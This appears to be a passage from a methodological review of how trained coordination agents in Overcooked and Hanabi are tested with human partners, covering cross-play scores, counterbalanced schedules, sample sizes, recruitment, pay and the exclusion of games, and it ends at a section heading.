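# Testing trained agents with human partners in coordination games: study design, sample size, and whether simulated partners predict human results

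## Coordination games and the partners an agent can be tested with

In a coordination game, all players receive the same reward and do well only if their actions fit together. Researchers who want artificial agents to work with people have mostly used two such games, the kitchen game Overcooked and the card game Hanabi. Their agents usually learn by reinforcement learning, in which a program plays many games and shifts toward the actions that brought reward. The training and much of the testing happen in simulation, although the intended partner is often a person who has never seen the agent before. Cooperating with a new partner without practicing together first is called zero-shot coordination. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports that over 700 papers on zero-shot coordination use Overcooked.

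### Why cooperation needs its own tests

Reinforcement learning had its great successes in competitive games such as Go. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) uses two small game trees to explain why those successes may not carry over to cooperation with humans. In both trees the agent moves first, left or right, and a human moves second. The first tree is zero-sum, so the human wants the agent's payoff to be as low as possible. The agent goes right because that guarantees it at least 3, and it gets 7 if the human blunders. In the second tree both players receive the same payoff. The agent goes left because the best human reply would give both players 8, but if the human blunders, both get 1, the worst outcome in the tree. Planning for a perfect opponent therefore guarantees the agent at least the payoff it planned for, even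 if the human makes mistakes, while planning for a perfect teammate does not.

Coordination can fail even when neither player blunders, because a game can have several equilibria, meaning sets of strategies from which no player gains by changing strategy alone. Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) point out in *The Hanabi Challenge* that equilibria are interchangeable in two-player zero-sum games, so each player can play their part of a different equilibrium and lose nothing. In a coordination game, however, two players who follow different but equally good equilibria may score nothing.

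Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, describe a coordination game with ten levers. Two strangers each pull one lever, and they earn 1 point if they pull the same one and nothing otherwise. If they have no way to tell the levers apart, they can only pull at random, for an expected reward of 0.1. If one lever pays 0.9 instead of 1, guessing among the other nine yields 1/9, or about 0.11, so two strangers who reason alike should both pull the lever that pays 0.9. Agents that train with copies of themselves instead settle on a lever that pays 1, collect the full reward in training, and fail when paired with an agent from another training run. Hu and colleagues (2020) proposed other-play, which randomly relabels the interchangeable parts of the game during training so that agents can't learn to rely on an arbitrary choice among them.

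*Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason why more training of the same kind does not help. In a zero-sum game, each copy of the agent gains by exploiting the other, which keeps producing new situations to learn from. In a coordination game, once two copies have found a strategy that works, neither gains by trying another.

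### Overcooked

Carroll and colleagues based the research version of Overcooked on a commercial video game. Two players each control a cook in a small grid kitchen. At each timestep, a cook can move up, down, left or right, stand still, or interact with the tile in front of it. The team puts three onions in a pot, waits 20 timesteps while the soup cooks, fetches a dish, fills it and carries it to the serving area. Each soup earns the team 20 points, and the cooks make as many as they can before time runs out.

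Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, replaced the onions with tomatoes, which is an unimportant change. But game length also varies between papers, so readers cannot compare raw totals across these studies. Carroll and colleagues used games of 400 timesteps. Strouse and colleagues used 540 when programs played each other and 300 when they played with people, and Zhang and colleagues used 200 with people.

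Five layouts, the kitchen maps on which the game takes place, have become standard:

- Cramped Room is one tight space. The cooks get in each other's way, and most of the work lies in not colliding.
- Asymmetric Advantages puts each cook in a separate room. One room has the ingredients far from the pots and the serving area close by; in the other it is the reverse. The team does best if each cook takes on the jobs that its own room makes short.
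- Coordination Ring is a loop. Both cooks can go clockwise or both anticlockwise, with equal success, but if they choose differently they block each other.
- Forced Coordination also has two rooms, with ingredients and dishes in one and the pots and serving area in the other. Neither cook can finish a soup alone.
- Counter Circuit is a loop around a counter. A cook can carry everything around it single-handed, but handing ingredients across the counter is faster, and that works only if the partner is there to take them.

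Both players can follow the whole kitchen, so nobody holds information that the other lacks. Hanabi differs on exactly this point.

### Hanabi

In Hanabi, a game for two to five people, players see everyone's cards except their own. The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and a single 5. The team tries to build one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5. Each player holds five cards in games with two or three players, and four cards in larger games.

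On each turn a player gives a hint, discards a card or plays a card. To give a hint, the player names a colour or a number and points out every matching card in one partner's hand, which uses one of the team's eight information tokens. Discarding a card recovers a token. A played card joins the stack for its colour if it is the next one in order; otherwise the team loses the card and one of its three lives. Completing a stack also recovers a token. The game ends when all five stacks are complete, when the team loses its third life, or when every player has had one more turn after the last card is drawn.

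A team scores one point for each card on the stacks, for a total between 0 and 25. Under the published rules, a team that loses all its lives scores 0, but many researchers, including Hu and colleagues (2020), let it keep the points it had. This choice can change the average score substantially if many games end this way.

Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game, too few to state the colour and number of all 25 cards it wants to play. Players therefore have to read more into a hint than it literally says. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes grounded information from conventions. A hint that a card is green gives grounded information, because the card is green whoever gives the hint. If the partners have also agreed to name a colour only when the card is playable, the hint means "play it" as well, by convention. Agents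 that train only with themselves invent conventions freely. In one pairing that Hu and colleagues (2020) examined, an agent hinted the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", but its separately trained partner took the hint to mean "play your second card".

### One score, four sets of partners

Write S(a, p) for the expected team score when agent *a* plays with partner *p*:

S(a, p) = E[ r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T ]

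Here r₁ to r_T are the shared rewards at each timestep, T is the length of the game, and E is the average over all sources of chance, including the shuffle of the deck, the starting positions, and any randomness in how either player acts. If the two seats differ, as in Forced Coordination, the average also covers who sits where.

The common scores are all averages of S, taken over different sets of partners. Suppose a method (a training procedure) has produced *n* agent instances, a₁ to aₙ, each from its own training run with its own random seed.

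- The self-play score is the average of S(aᵢ, aᵢ): every instance plays with a copy of itself.
- The cross-play score is the average of S(aᵢ, aⱼ) over all n(n − 1) ordered pairs with i ≠ j. The partners can also come from other methods.
- The human-proxy score is the average of S(aᵢ, h), where *h* is a human proxy, a program built from records of human play.
- The human score is the same average with *h* ranging over real people.

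*Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) takes self-play and cross-play scores from one square table with a row and a column for every agent instance. The diagonal gives the self-play score, and the other cells give the cross-play score. The gap between them shows how far an agent depends on habits that only its own copies share. Hu and colleagues (2020), for example, tested a strong Hanabi method that averaged 23.97 points in self-play and 2.52 in cross-play.

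In Overcooked, the gap depends on the layout. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) trained ten agent instances on each of the five layouts, first in ordinary self-play and then in self-play that started from positions collected from games between different instances. The instances never trained with each other.

| Layout | Self-play score | Cross-play score | Cross-play score, varied starting positions |
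|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 140 |

Gessler and colleagues conclude that most failures came from positions the agents had never seen and few from clashing conventions, which makes Overcooked a poor test of coordination itself. Their new version, OvercookedV2, limits what each cook can see and hides some information from them. Their explanation fits the Forced Coordination layout best. In Coordination Ring, the self-play score also rose, to 269, and a gap of 71 points remained. The cause of the failures may matter little to a person playing with the agent, since people also move into positions the agent has never seen.

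Hu and colleagues (2020) introduced cross-play as a convenient proxy for play with people. If two runs of one method cannot work together, an agent trained with that method is unlikely to work with a stranger. Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, call a high cross-play score necessary but not sufficient, and every run of a method could learn the same convention, one that no person would guess. Cross-play scores also normally come from a single code base run with several seeds, which might make a method look better than it would if other people implemented it. This problem looks less serious, because Wolski and colleagues compared 11 variants of the code for other-play on the card game Yokai and found average scores of 4.89 within a variant and 4.85 across variants. However, they tested no other method or game.

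Researchers also assemble pools of held-out partners, which the agent did not train with. Chirra and colleagues object that a varied pool may not resemble anyone the agent will actually play with. Human proxies are meant to answer that objection. The Hanabi proxies from *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) stay private so that nobody can tune an agent to them.

The human score also differs from the rest because people learn as they play, whereas the formula assumes that the partner plays in a fixed way, as a program can. Carroll and colleagues watched participants work out an agent's habits during a game and adjust to them, so S for a person's first game with an agent may not equal S for the fourth.

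### How the agents are trained

In **self-play**, the agent trains with copies of itself. This is the simplest method and the usual baseline, and it produces the arbitrary habits described above.

In **population play**, several agents train together in random pairings. Strouse and colleagues note that in coordination games the agents still tend to drift toward a single way of playing.

**Training with a behaviour-cloned human model.** In behaviour cloning, researchers record games between people and fit a model that predicts a person's next action from the current position. The agent then trains with that model as its partner. Carroll and colleagues used this method in Overcooked. Its drawback is that somebody has to collect the human games first.

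In **fictitious co-play**, Strouse and colleagues first trained 32 self-play agents separately and saved each at three stages: untrained, halfway to its final reward, and fully trained. They then froze these saved versions and trained one new agent to play well with them all. The separate runs produce partners with different habits, and the early versions stand in for less skilled partners.

Jha and colleagues kept self-play but constantly changed the kitchen during training, using a generator that can produce about 10¹⁷ solvable layouts. Habits that suit only one kitchen no longer help the agent. Zhang and colleagues combined varied layouts with a population of partners.

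In **off-belief learning**, the agent interprets its partner's past moves as if a fixed starting policy, such as a purely random one, had produced them, but assumes all future moves will be sensible. A random player's hint carries no hidden message, so the agent takes "green" to mean only green. Hu and colleagues (2021) proved that the procedure has a single solution for a given starting policy, so separate runs should in principle produce the same policy. Repeating the procedure with the result as the new starting policy adds conventions one layer at a time.

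Language models are a recent addition to the partners an agent can be tested with. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) gave them a game in which one player sees a cat or a dog and can either signal with a lamp or give up 5 points to let the partner look. A correct guess earns 10 points. Players who have never met have no agreed meaning for the lamp, so they should give up the 5 points. In one failed game, Gemini 3 Pro took "on" to mean cat, while GPT-5.2 took it to mean dog. Chirra and colleagues had newer models write the agent as a program, test it and revise it. On one OvercookedV2 layout, programs by GPT-6 Astra scored 198 in self-play and 191 in cross-play, compared with 172 and 36 for agents trained by ordinary self-play.

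### Cheap games and scarce ones

A turn of simulated Hanabi takes about a tenth of a millisecond, according to Bard and colleagues. Jha and colleagues' Overcooked system runs 10 million timesteps a minute on one graphics processor, including training. Strouse and colleagues recruited 114 people to play 20 one-minute games each in sessions of about half an hour, and paid them $10.74 on average, for a total of 2,280 games and roughly $1,200. Jha and colleagues' system would run the same number of timesteps in about four seconds.

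The sums are modest, and other obstacles matter more. Bard and colleagues note that players are hard to find and get tired, and that online Hanabi players often abandon a game once a perfect score is out of reach. A person also stops being a new partner for an agent after their first game together. Hu and colleagues (2020) could run 10,000 games of Hanabi with every pair of programs, but their 20 human volunteers played one game with each of two agents.

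Running many simulated games can measure the average score for a particular pair of programs almost exactly, but more games with the same partners won't show whether either program plays like a person. Human games provide the right partners, but there are so few of these games that luck, skill and practice can hide the difference between two agents. Researchers therefore need to know how much a few hundred or a few thousand human games can establish, and which of the remaining questions simulated partners can answer reliably.

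## Assigning people to agents over repeated games

Researchers planning a study with human partners first decide which agents each person will play with, and in what order. In a between-participant design, each person plays with only one method's agent, so researchers compare methods by comparing groups of people. In a within-participant design, each person plays with several methods' agents, so researchers can compare scores from the same person. In both designs, people usually play several games, because a game takes about a minute and recruiting and teaching someone for just one would be wasteful. But players change as they play, and a poor schedule can make those changes look like differences between agents.

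### Two protocols

Carroll and colleagues used a between-participant design to compare three training methods: self-play, a form of population play with three agents, and training with a behaviour-cloned human model. They recruited 60 paid workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk and assigned each to one method. Every participant played all five layouts, in the same order that pairs of people had followed when the researchers recorded human games for their models. The researchers had trained a separate neural network for each layout, so each participant played with five different networks, all trained by the same method.

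The fixed order doesn't favor any method, because all groups, including the human pairs, have had the same amount of practice when they reach a given layout. But it makes the layouts harder to compare. If teams do badly on the first one, the layout may be hard or the players may be new to the game. Each method is also tested with different people. With equal groups, about 20 people would have played with each method, so a few skilled players could noticeably raise one group's average. Random assignment gives every method the same chance of getting skilled players, but it can't guarantee an even split.

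Strouse and colleagues used a within-participant design with 114 people. Each person read the instructions and played a guided practice game alone, making one soup. They then played 20 games with partners, four on each of five layouts, with the layouts in a new random order for each person. The partners were five kinds of agent: the four main methods (self-play, population play, training with a behaviour-cloned model, and fictitious co-play) and a version of fictitious co-play without the early saved partners. For each layout, the researchers drew four different agents. After every two games, participants marked on a five-point scale which of the last two partners they preferred. Both games were on the same layout, so an easy or awkward layout could not favour one partner.

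In this design, a skilled player raises the score of every method they play with, so most of the effect of skill cancels out when researchers compare the methods. Each method is also tested with more people. Here all 114 participants played with every method, whereas a between-participant study would have split them into five groups of about 23. Participants can also say which of two partners they prefer, which they could not do if they had played with only one. However, each partner may affect how a person plays with the next, which cannot happen between methods if each person plays with only one method.

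*Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) used a design in between. Each of its 130 participants compared the agent from the paper's new method with one other agent, assigned at random. Comparisons with the new method are therefore within participants, but no participant compared two older methods, so comparisons among the older methods are between groups.

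### What changes from one game to the next

At first, people are learning the game itself, such as the keys, the recipe and the kitchen layout. Tutorials and practice games teach some of this before scoring starts, and some researchers also discard the first game with a partner. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, 2023) had each of 25 people play two games alone on a layout, then two with each of four agents, in random order. Solo games also give a baseline for judging how much a partner adds to what the person can do alone. A second round of solo games at the end of the session would show how much the person had improved at the game itself, apart from any partner's contribution.

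Solo games in Overcooked are no use for Forced Coordination, which takes two cooks. On Counter Circuit, a person who practises alone may keep carrying everything around the loop even when a partner is waiting across the counter. Practice on one layout also helps on the next. Sarkar and colleagues' participants always finished Cramped Room before they started Coordination Ring. By their first team game on Coordination Ring, they had played 12 games and met agents from all four methods, so comparing the two layouts partly means comparing beginners with experienced players.

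People also learn how each partner plays. One participant in the study by Strouse and colleagues wrote that it took quite some time to work out a strategy with some partners, while "the strategy was almost instant with other partners". A schedule should not try to remove this learning entirely, because researchers often want to measure it.

Habits formed with one partner can carry over to the next. Someone who has just played with an agent that never gives way may hang back when the next agent would have made room. Ratings can also depend on which agents a person has already played with. One participant in Sarkar and colleagues' study, who had evidently played with agent S earlier, described another agent as "somehow worse than S".

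Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2026), in *CooT*, measured carry-over in an artificial agent, also called CooT. Its input includes the records of its last five games, so it can adjust to a partner without further training. They let it get used to one artificial partner on Coordination Ring and then switched to another. CooT needed six games to reach its usual score when it went from a partner that preferred to keep moving to one that avoided picking up dishes, but only two games in the opposite direction. People may adjust faster or slower than CooT, but there is no reason to expect their carry-over to be the same in both directions. An agent with this kind of memory can also carry habits from one participant to the next unless researchers clear its memory in between.

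Finally, people get tired or bored. Sessions in the study by Sarkar and colleagues, for example, lasted about 40 minutes. Shorter sessions and breaks help, but some fatigue will remain, so researchers can vary the order of the agents so that the same one doesn't always come last.

### A counterbalanced schedule for four methods

The simplest way to spread practice and fatigue over the methods is to draw a random order for each person. This works on average, but a small study can be unlucky. With 24 people and four methods, each method should come first for six people, but the standard deviation is about two, so it would be unremarkable for one method to come first four times and another eight times. Counterbalancing fixes the numbers in advance. Call the methods A, B, C and D. Four methods have 24 possible orders, but these four are enough:

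| Order | 1st partner | 2nd partner | 3rd partner | 4th partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | D | C |
| 2 | B | C | A | D |
| 3 | C | D | B | A |
| 4 | D | A | C | B |

The four orders form a balanced Latin square, which means that each method appears once in every position and comes directly after each of the others once. For example, B follows A in order 1, D in order 3 and C in order 4. With 24 people, six get each order.

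Suppose all four methods are equally good, and a newcomer's team delivers 4 soups with any of them. Practice adds 1 soup in the second position and 1.5 in the third and fourth. If everyone played in the order A, B, C, D, the averages would be 4, 5, 5.5 and 5.5, and C and D would look much better than A. Under the balanced schedule, each method gets the average benefit of practice, (0 + 1 + 1.5 + 1.5) / 4 = 1, and all four average 5 soups.

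Carry-over can bias the comparison even when the schedule is perfectly balanced. Suppose D's agent is so accommodating that people who have just played with it expect the next partner to get out of the way too, and deliver one fewer soup as a result. A, B and C each follow D in one order out of four, so their averages fall from 5 to 4.75. D never follows itself, so its average stays at 5, and it appears to be a quarter of a soup better than methods that are just as good. Random order has the same bias, and recruiting more people would make the estimates more precise without removing it.

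Researchers can look for carry-over in the data, for instance by comparing C's scores after D with C's scores after A, although only six people contribute to each side. They can also compare only the games each person played with their first agent, since nothing has carried over from another agent, but this makes the study a between-participant one with six people per method. If the results from these first games differ greatly from the results from all the games, the full set is suspect, but with so few people the difference may also be due to chance.

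Layouts and seats need the same care. A study with several layouts can start each person on a different row of the table in each layout. In uneven layouts, the seat may matter as much as the training method. On Asymmetric Advantages, Carroll and colleagues found that the agent trained with a human model beat both self-play methods and human pairs in one seat. In the other seat, it had learned to leave most of the hard work to its partner.

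### Several agents from each method

A is a training method, and each run of it produces a somewhat different agent, but the schedule so far treats A as a single agent. If all 24 people play with the agent from one run, the study measures that agent precisely but gives little idea of how an agent from another run would do, and adding more people won't fix this.

How much trained instances of the same method differ depends on the method and the partner. Strouse and colleagues trained five instances of most methods for their simulated tests and paired them with a human proxy. Fictitious co-play averaged 10.6 deliveries per game, with a standard deviation of 0.5 between instances. The version trained without partners saved early in training averaged 4.7, with a standard deviation of 0.4. The choice of instance hardly matters when the gap is that large, but it would matter for two methods half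 a delivery apart. Real people may also react to the quirks of a particular instance in ways that a proxy does not. Strouse and colleagues do not state how many instances played with people.

The five population-play agents tested were the first five from a single population of 32. These agents learned from one another in the same training run, so they probably resemble each other more than five agents from separate populations would. Testing them shows how agents vary within one run, but not how a second run would turn out.

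The schedule above can include several instances of each method without adding games. Six people follow each order, so researchers can train six instances of each method, A1 to A6, B1 to B6 and so on. The first person in each order plays with A1, B1, C1 and D1, the second with A2, B2, C2 and D2, and so on. Each instance then plays with four people, once in each position. Shifting the numbers from one order to the next, so that A1's partner also plays with B1 in order 1 but with B2 in order 2, keeps A1 and B1 from always sharing the same people.

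Another option is to give each person a new instance of the same method in every game. This covers more pairings of people and agents, but the person never gets to know any one agent, so it suits only studies of first meetings. Carroll and colleagues used a separate network for each layout, which had a similar effect. A third option is to pick the instance with the best simulated score and test only that one with people. This is reasonable if that agent is the product, but it is a biased test of the method, because it shows only the best of several runs and makes the human result depend on the simulated scores.

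### First contact and adaptation

Sₖ(a) is the average score of agent *a* in its *k*-th game with each new human partner. S₁(a) measures performance at first contact, which is zero-shot coordination in the strict sense. The later values trace a learning curve, and the average over the last few games measures performance after adaptation.

One game per agent is enough to measure how well an agent plays with a stranger. To measure how well the team plays once the person and agent are used to each other, or how long that takes, each person needs to play several games in a row with the same agent. Suppose one agent scores 5 soups in every game, while another starts at 3 but reaches 6 by the fifth game, as people learn which way it walks. The second agent is a worse partner for a single game but a better one over a long session. Averaging the scores over eight games would hide this difference.

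In Carroll and colleagues' study, the agent trained with a human model beat the self-play agents by less when the partners were real people than when the partner was a human proxy. They suspected that people learn to work around the odd but regular behavior of self-play agents, which the proxy cannot do, and that people have less to work around with the agent trained with a human model. If they are right, the gap between the methods should shrink further in longer blocks.

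Even the protocol of Strouse and colleagues, with one game per agent in each kitchen, does not measure only first meetings. Each person played 20 games with five kinds of agent, so only five games could be a first meeting with a new kind. In the other 15, the person had already played with that kind of agent in another kitchen, and perhaps with the same agent, since Strouse and colleagues trained each one to play in all the kitchens.

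A person's score may rise over a block because they have got used to the partner or just because they have become better at Overcooked. One way to separate the two is to end the block with a game alongside an unfamiliar agent. If the score holds, most of the learning was about the game, and if it falls back to the level of the first game, most of it was about the partner.

Wang and colleagues had people play each agent in a block of consecutive games because CooT is meant to adapt. Each of 36 people played eight games on Coordination Ring with each of four agents, in random order, and knew the agents only by colour. CooT's teams averaged 63.5 points, compared with 53.0 for the next best agent, and half of the participants chose CooT as the best partner. This is good evidence that people do well with CooT over eight games, but weaker evidence that its adaptation is the reason, since the average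 includes the first game, when CooT has no record of the partner. Under their protocol, CooT's memory starts empty and holds five games, so it is full only for the last three games of a block.

The participants' comments do not establish whether CooT adapted to them. Nine mentioned CooT adapting, but three said the same of a behaviour-cloned agent that chose each action from the current position alone and so could not learn during play. One person wrote of that agent, "He acts stupid at first but learns very fast." Presumably the person had adapted and credited the agent. To show that an agent adapts to people, researchers would have to compare it with the same agent with its memory switched off.

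McDonald and Gonzalez (2026), in *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium*, followed teams for longer. They rebuilt Cramped Room with their own software and trained one agent in self-play. Each participant played 20 games with the same partner, either another participant or the agent. After excluding inactive players, they had 18 human pairs and 23 human-AI teams. The human pairs improved steadily. The human-AI teams showed no statistically significant change, although the people in them delivered a growing share of the soups.

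McDonald and Gonzalez's explanation is that the agent is skilled enough to do most of the work alone, so a person's progress barely shows in the total. That may be part of the reason, but the teams had room to improve, because two copies of the agent delivered about 7.5 soups per game, substantially more than the agent did with a person. Another possible reason is that both members of a human pair learn and can settle on a division of work together, whereas a person paired with a fixed agent has to do all the adjusting.

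The experiment can't show which explanation is right. McDonald and Gonzalez recruited the two groups separately rather than assigning people at random, so the groups may have differed from the start. They used a single agent and a single layout, and describe the work as a demonstration of their software. The layout, Cramped Room, is a particular weakness because there may be little about a partner to learn in it. Gessler and colleagues found that even agents from separate training runs play together there almost as well as copies of the same agent. The level scores count slightly against the guess that people gain a lot by getting used to self-play agents, but Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit would be a much better layout for testing it.

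### Human teams as a reference

A score of 60 points is hard to interpret without a comparison, and the obvious one is the score of a team of two people. Carroll and colleagues took this comparison from the games they had recorded to build their human models. Those games lasted about 1,200 timesteps and the games with agents lasted 400, so they counted only the points scored by timestep 400. Players who know that a game is about to end can rush out a last soup. The recorded players had no reason to do so at timestep 400, but Carroll and colleagues expected the effect to be small. They had also removed pairs that scored less than roughly what one person could manage alone, which probably made the human score harder to beat. On some layouts, the agent trained with a human model still scored higher with human partners than the human pairs did.

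A human-AI team can outscore a pair of newcomers without the agent being a better partner than a person in general, because both newcomers are still learning, while the agent has had millions of timesteps of practice. McDonald and Gonzalez found that human pairs' scores rise with practice, so a human-AI team could beat human pairs in their first game and lose to them in their twentieth. A fair comparison therefore needs human pairs who have played the same number of games as the human-AI teams, on the same layouts in the same order.

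An expert human partner is a more demanding comparison. Sarkar and colleagues had eight people play with a human expert who had trained to adapt to different styles of play. These teams averaged 3.25 soups on Coordination Ring, while teams with the best agent, which came from the study's own method, averaged 3.68. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045). The researchers concluded that the agent surpassed human-level performance.

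The eight people had already played with all the agents before they played with the expert, which favoured the expert and makes the agent's lead more impressive. But these eight played in person, while the 25 people whose games produced the agents' scores played online, and the two groups may have differed in skill or in how seriously they took the game. Sarkar and colleagues could have compared each of the eight people's scores with the expert to the same person's scores with the agent, but they compared the two groups instead. They also tested only one expert, which is too small a sample of human partners, just as one training run is too small a sample of a method's results.

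A study can avoid most of these problems by treating human partners as a fifth method in the counterbalanced schedule. The same participants then play with agents and with a person, and on average they have had the same amount of practice before each. This is harder to organise, because a fully balanced schedule with five kinds of partner needs ten orders instead of four, and two participants have to be ready for their human game at the same time. If one drops out, the other loses a partner.

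## Who takes part, what they are told, and which games are removed

A balanced schedule lets researchers compare methods fairly among the people who took part, but the ranking might differ with other people. The ranking can also depend on how researchers pay participants, what they tell them about their partners, and whether they keep games in which someone hardly tried.

### Crowd workers, students and expert players

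Many Overcooked studies recruit through crowd-work sites, where people do short tasks for pay. Carroll and colleagues used Mechanical Turk, and their participants were 20 to 59 years old. Zhang and colleagues used Prolific, and their participants were 19 to 72. Strouse and colleagues also used Prolific, but admitted only US residents with at least 20 approved studies and an approval rate of at least 95%. That rule keeps out careless workers and favours people who follow a researcher's instructions well. Results from these sites apply to adults of many ages, but less well to people who would never sign up for a paid study.

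University samples are usually younger. The 36 participants in *Who is Helping Whom?* (2025) were 18 to 31, and 64% of them did not know Overcooked. Li and colleagues recruited 148 people at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and kept 130, of whom 70 had never played the commercial game and only 7 called themselves experts. Results from these samples describe young beginners, and an agent that needs a quick partner might look better with them than with 60-year-olds.

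The invitation also affects who takes part. Sarkar and colleagues advertised their study as "Playing with AI Agents in the Overcooked Video Game", which may have attracted people curious about AI and put off those who dislike it.

Hanabi is harder to learn, and its enthusiasts have their own forums and conventions, so skill matters more. In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022) recruited 56 "testers" through BoardGameArena's forum, Reddit, two Discord groups, and advertisements on Twitter and Facebook. They separately hired experts, each with more than 500 hours of play, from a well-known Discord group. Each tester played with one expert and two agents, in random order.

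Both agents had learned from about 240,000 human games on BoardGameArena. The baseline, BR-BC, trained with a behaviour-cloned human model as its partner. The new agent, piKL3, trained with a model that covered several skill levels, stayed closer to human moves, and also searched ahead during play. The testers rated their own skill, and their average scores were as follows:

| Testers | With a human expert | With BR-BC | With piKL3 |
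|---|---|---|---|
| All (56) | 14.5 | 16.7 | 17.2 |
| Newcomers (2) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 |
| Beginners (17) | 9.1 | 14.8 | 14.5 |
| Intermediate (23) | 14.6 | 19.5 | 18.5 |
| Experts (14) | 23.1 | 16.9 | 19.3 |

Hu and colleagues (2022) conclude that both agents outperformed human experts as partners for a varied group of strangers. That holds for this group, but the expert testers did much better with other experts, probably because they shared conventions. Only a quarter of the testers were experts. If 60% had been, with the same scores at each skill level, the human experts would have come out slightly ahead of both agents. The groups are small and the standard errors large, so the exact share of experts at which the ranking changes is uncertain, but the overall average clearly depends on who answered the advertisement.

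piKL3's small lead over BR-BC also came from the experts. The other 42 testers averaged 16.7 with BR-BC and 16.5 with piKL3. Hu and colleagues (2022) therefore ran a second study in which experts played up to 20 games, alternating between the two agents. They averaged 22.2 points with piKL3 over 113 games and 21.2 with BR-BC over 111 (p = .097, where p is the chance of a difference at least this large if the agents were equally good). They played perfect games 32% of the time with piKL3 and 23% with BR-BC (p = .058). This is moderate evidence that piKL3 is the better partner for experts who have time to get used to it, but it is not evidence about beginners.

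### Pay and comprehension checks

Researchers often pay a bonus for good play so that participants have a reason to try. Strouse and colleagues paid a fixed $4 plus 10 cents per soup, and the average bonus was $6.74, well over half of the total pay. In their second study, Hu and colleagues (2022) paid 60 cents per point, so a perfect game of Hanabi earned $15. Testers in their first study received a $40 or $80 gift card for completing the games, and the 30 participants in *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) received a $10 gift card. Participants who receive a flat payment lose no money by playing carelessly. When there is a bonus, however, a poor partner reduces the participant's pay, which might make ratings of that partner harsher.

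Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025), in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, had participants play four games of Hanabi with each of two agents and paid them $5 plus $1 for each point of their average score. The first game with each agent counted toward neither the bonus nor the analysis, and participants knew that it did not affect their pay. They could therefore use that game to see what the agent would do without distorting the results. The drawback is that the analysis leaves out how people play with an agent they have just met.

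Siu and colleagues also showed people pictures of game positions before play, asked questions about them, explained the answers, and turned away anyone who got too many wrong. This check can't favour a method, because people take it before they meet an agent, but it limits the results to people who pick up the rules quickly. Checks after a game are riskier, since someone who fails an attention question may have stopped paying attention because their partner played badly.

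### Hiding the partner's identity

Researchers can hide which agent a participant is playing with, or that the partner is an agent at all. In Siu and colleagues' study, participants knew their partners only as the "first bot" and the "second bot", which is enough to stop a method's name or reputation from influencing the ratings.

In their first study, Hu and colleagues (2022) gave every player, human or AI, a random username and switched off the chat. The agents also paused before each move, and paused longer when no action stood out. The pauses made them harder to recognise and hid the difference in computing time between the two agents. In Overcooked, speed is the most obvious sign that a player is an AI. *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025) limited how often its agents could act, to match an average human player.

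How much the label "AI" matters seems to depend on the task. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* reports that in all five games tested, including a coordination game, people made choices that lowered payoffs when they knew an AI was deciding for the other side. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, people who knew what they were playing with cooperated as much with fair agents as with humans, but less with agents that were selfish or always cooperative. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) found that in a game where players pay into a common pot, the group's behaviour predicted cooperation but the label did not.

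In most of these games, a player can gain at the other's expense, so the label may change how generous people feel. Overcooked partners share every reward, so they have less reason to hold back. In the closest comparison, *Trust in an AI Versus a Human Teammate*, people solved chess puzzles and designed trusses with an AI that researchers presented as either an AI or a human. The label had no significant effect on joint performance, although people accepted the teammate's decisions more often when they believed it was an AI. The label therefore probably matters less for scores in coordination games than for generosity in economic ones, but it can still lead people to experiment on their partner.

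Researchers can hide which players are AI without lying to participants. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), a road-choice experiment with groups of 20, participants knew that some players were AI, but not how many or which. *Behavioral Cues of Humanness in Complex Environments* tested whether people could tell the difference in a video game. One group of 22 people played with humans, another 22 with a simple AI, and another 22 with a more social AI. People judged correctly whether their co-players were human 61% of the time in the human and simple-AI groups combined, and 57% of the time in the human and social-AI groups combined. Neither result was significantly better than guessing. With only 44 people in each comparison, the experiment could easily have missed an ability to tell humans from AI, so researchers should ask their own participants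 what they believed about their co-players.

### The 41 games that Carroll and colleagues removed

Carroll and colleagues told participants they would play with AI agents. They inspected the recorded games by hand and found some in which the person did nothing or the recording was too short. In many others, the person made little effort to cook and mostly watched the agent or got in its way. The researchers suspected these people were testing the agent to see where it would break. They removed both kinds of game, 41 in total: 15 with population-play agents, 11 with self-play agents and 15 with the agent trained with a human model.

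With the games removed, the agent trained with a human model beat self-play at p = .01. With the games kept, it still scored higher than self-play, but the difference narrowly missed the usual .05 threshold (p = .06). Its lead over population play was significant at p < .01 in both analyses. Carroll and colleagues report that average scores were mostly similar in the two analyses and that keeping the games mainly increased the standard errors.

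Two details make the second analysis harder to interpret. The paper reports p < .01 for the test of any difference among the three methods, but F(2, 250) = 4.10 corresponds to p ≈ .018. The second number in the brackets should fall by one for each game removed, but removing 41 games lowered it by only 26, from 250 to 224. The analysis of "all the data" had therefore probably already left out about 15 of those games, perhaps the broken ones.

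### Noise, or a response to a poor partner?

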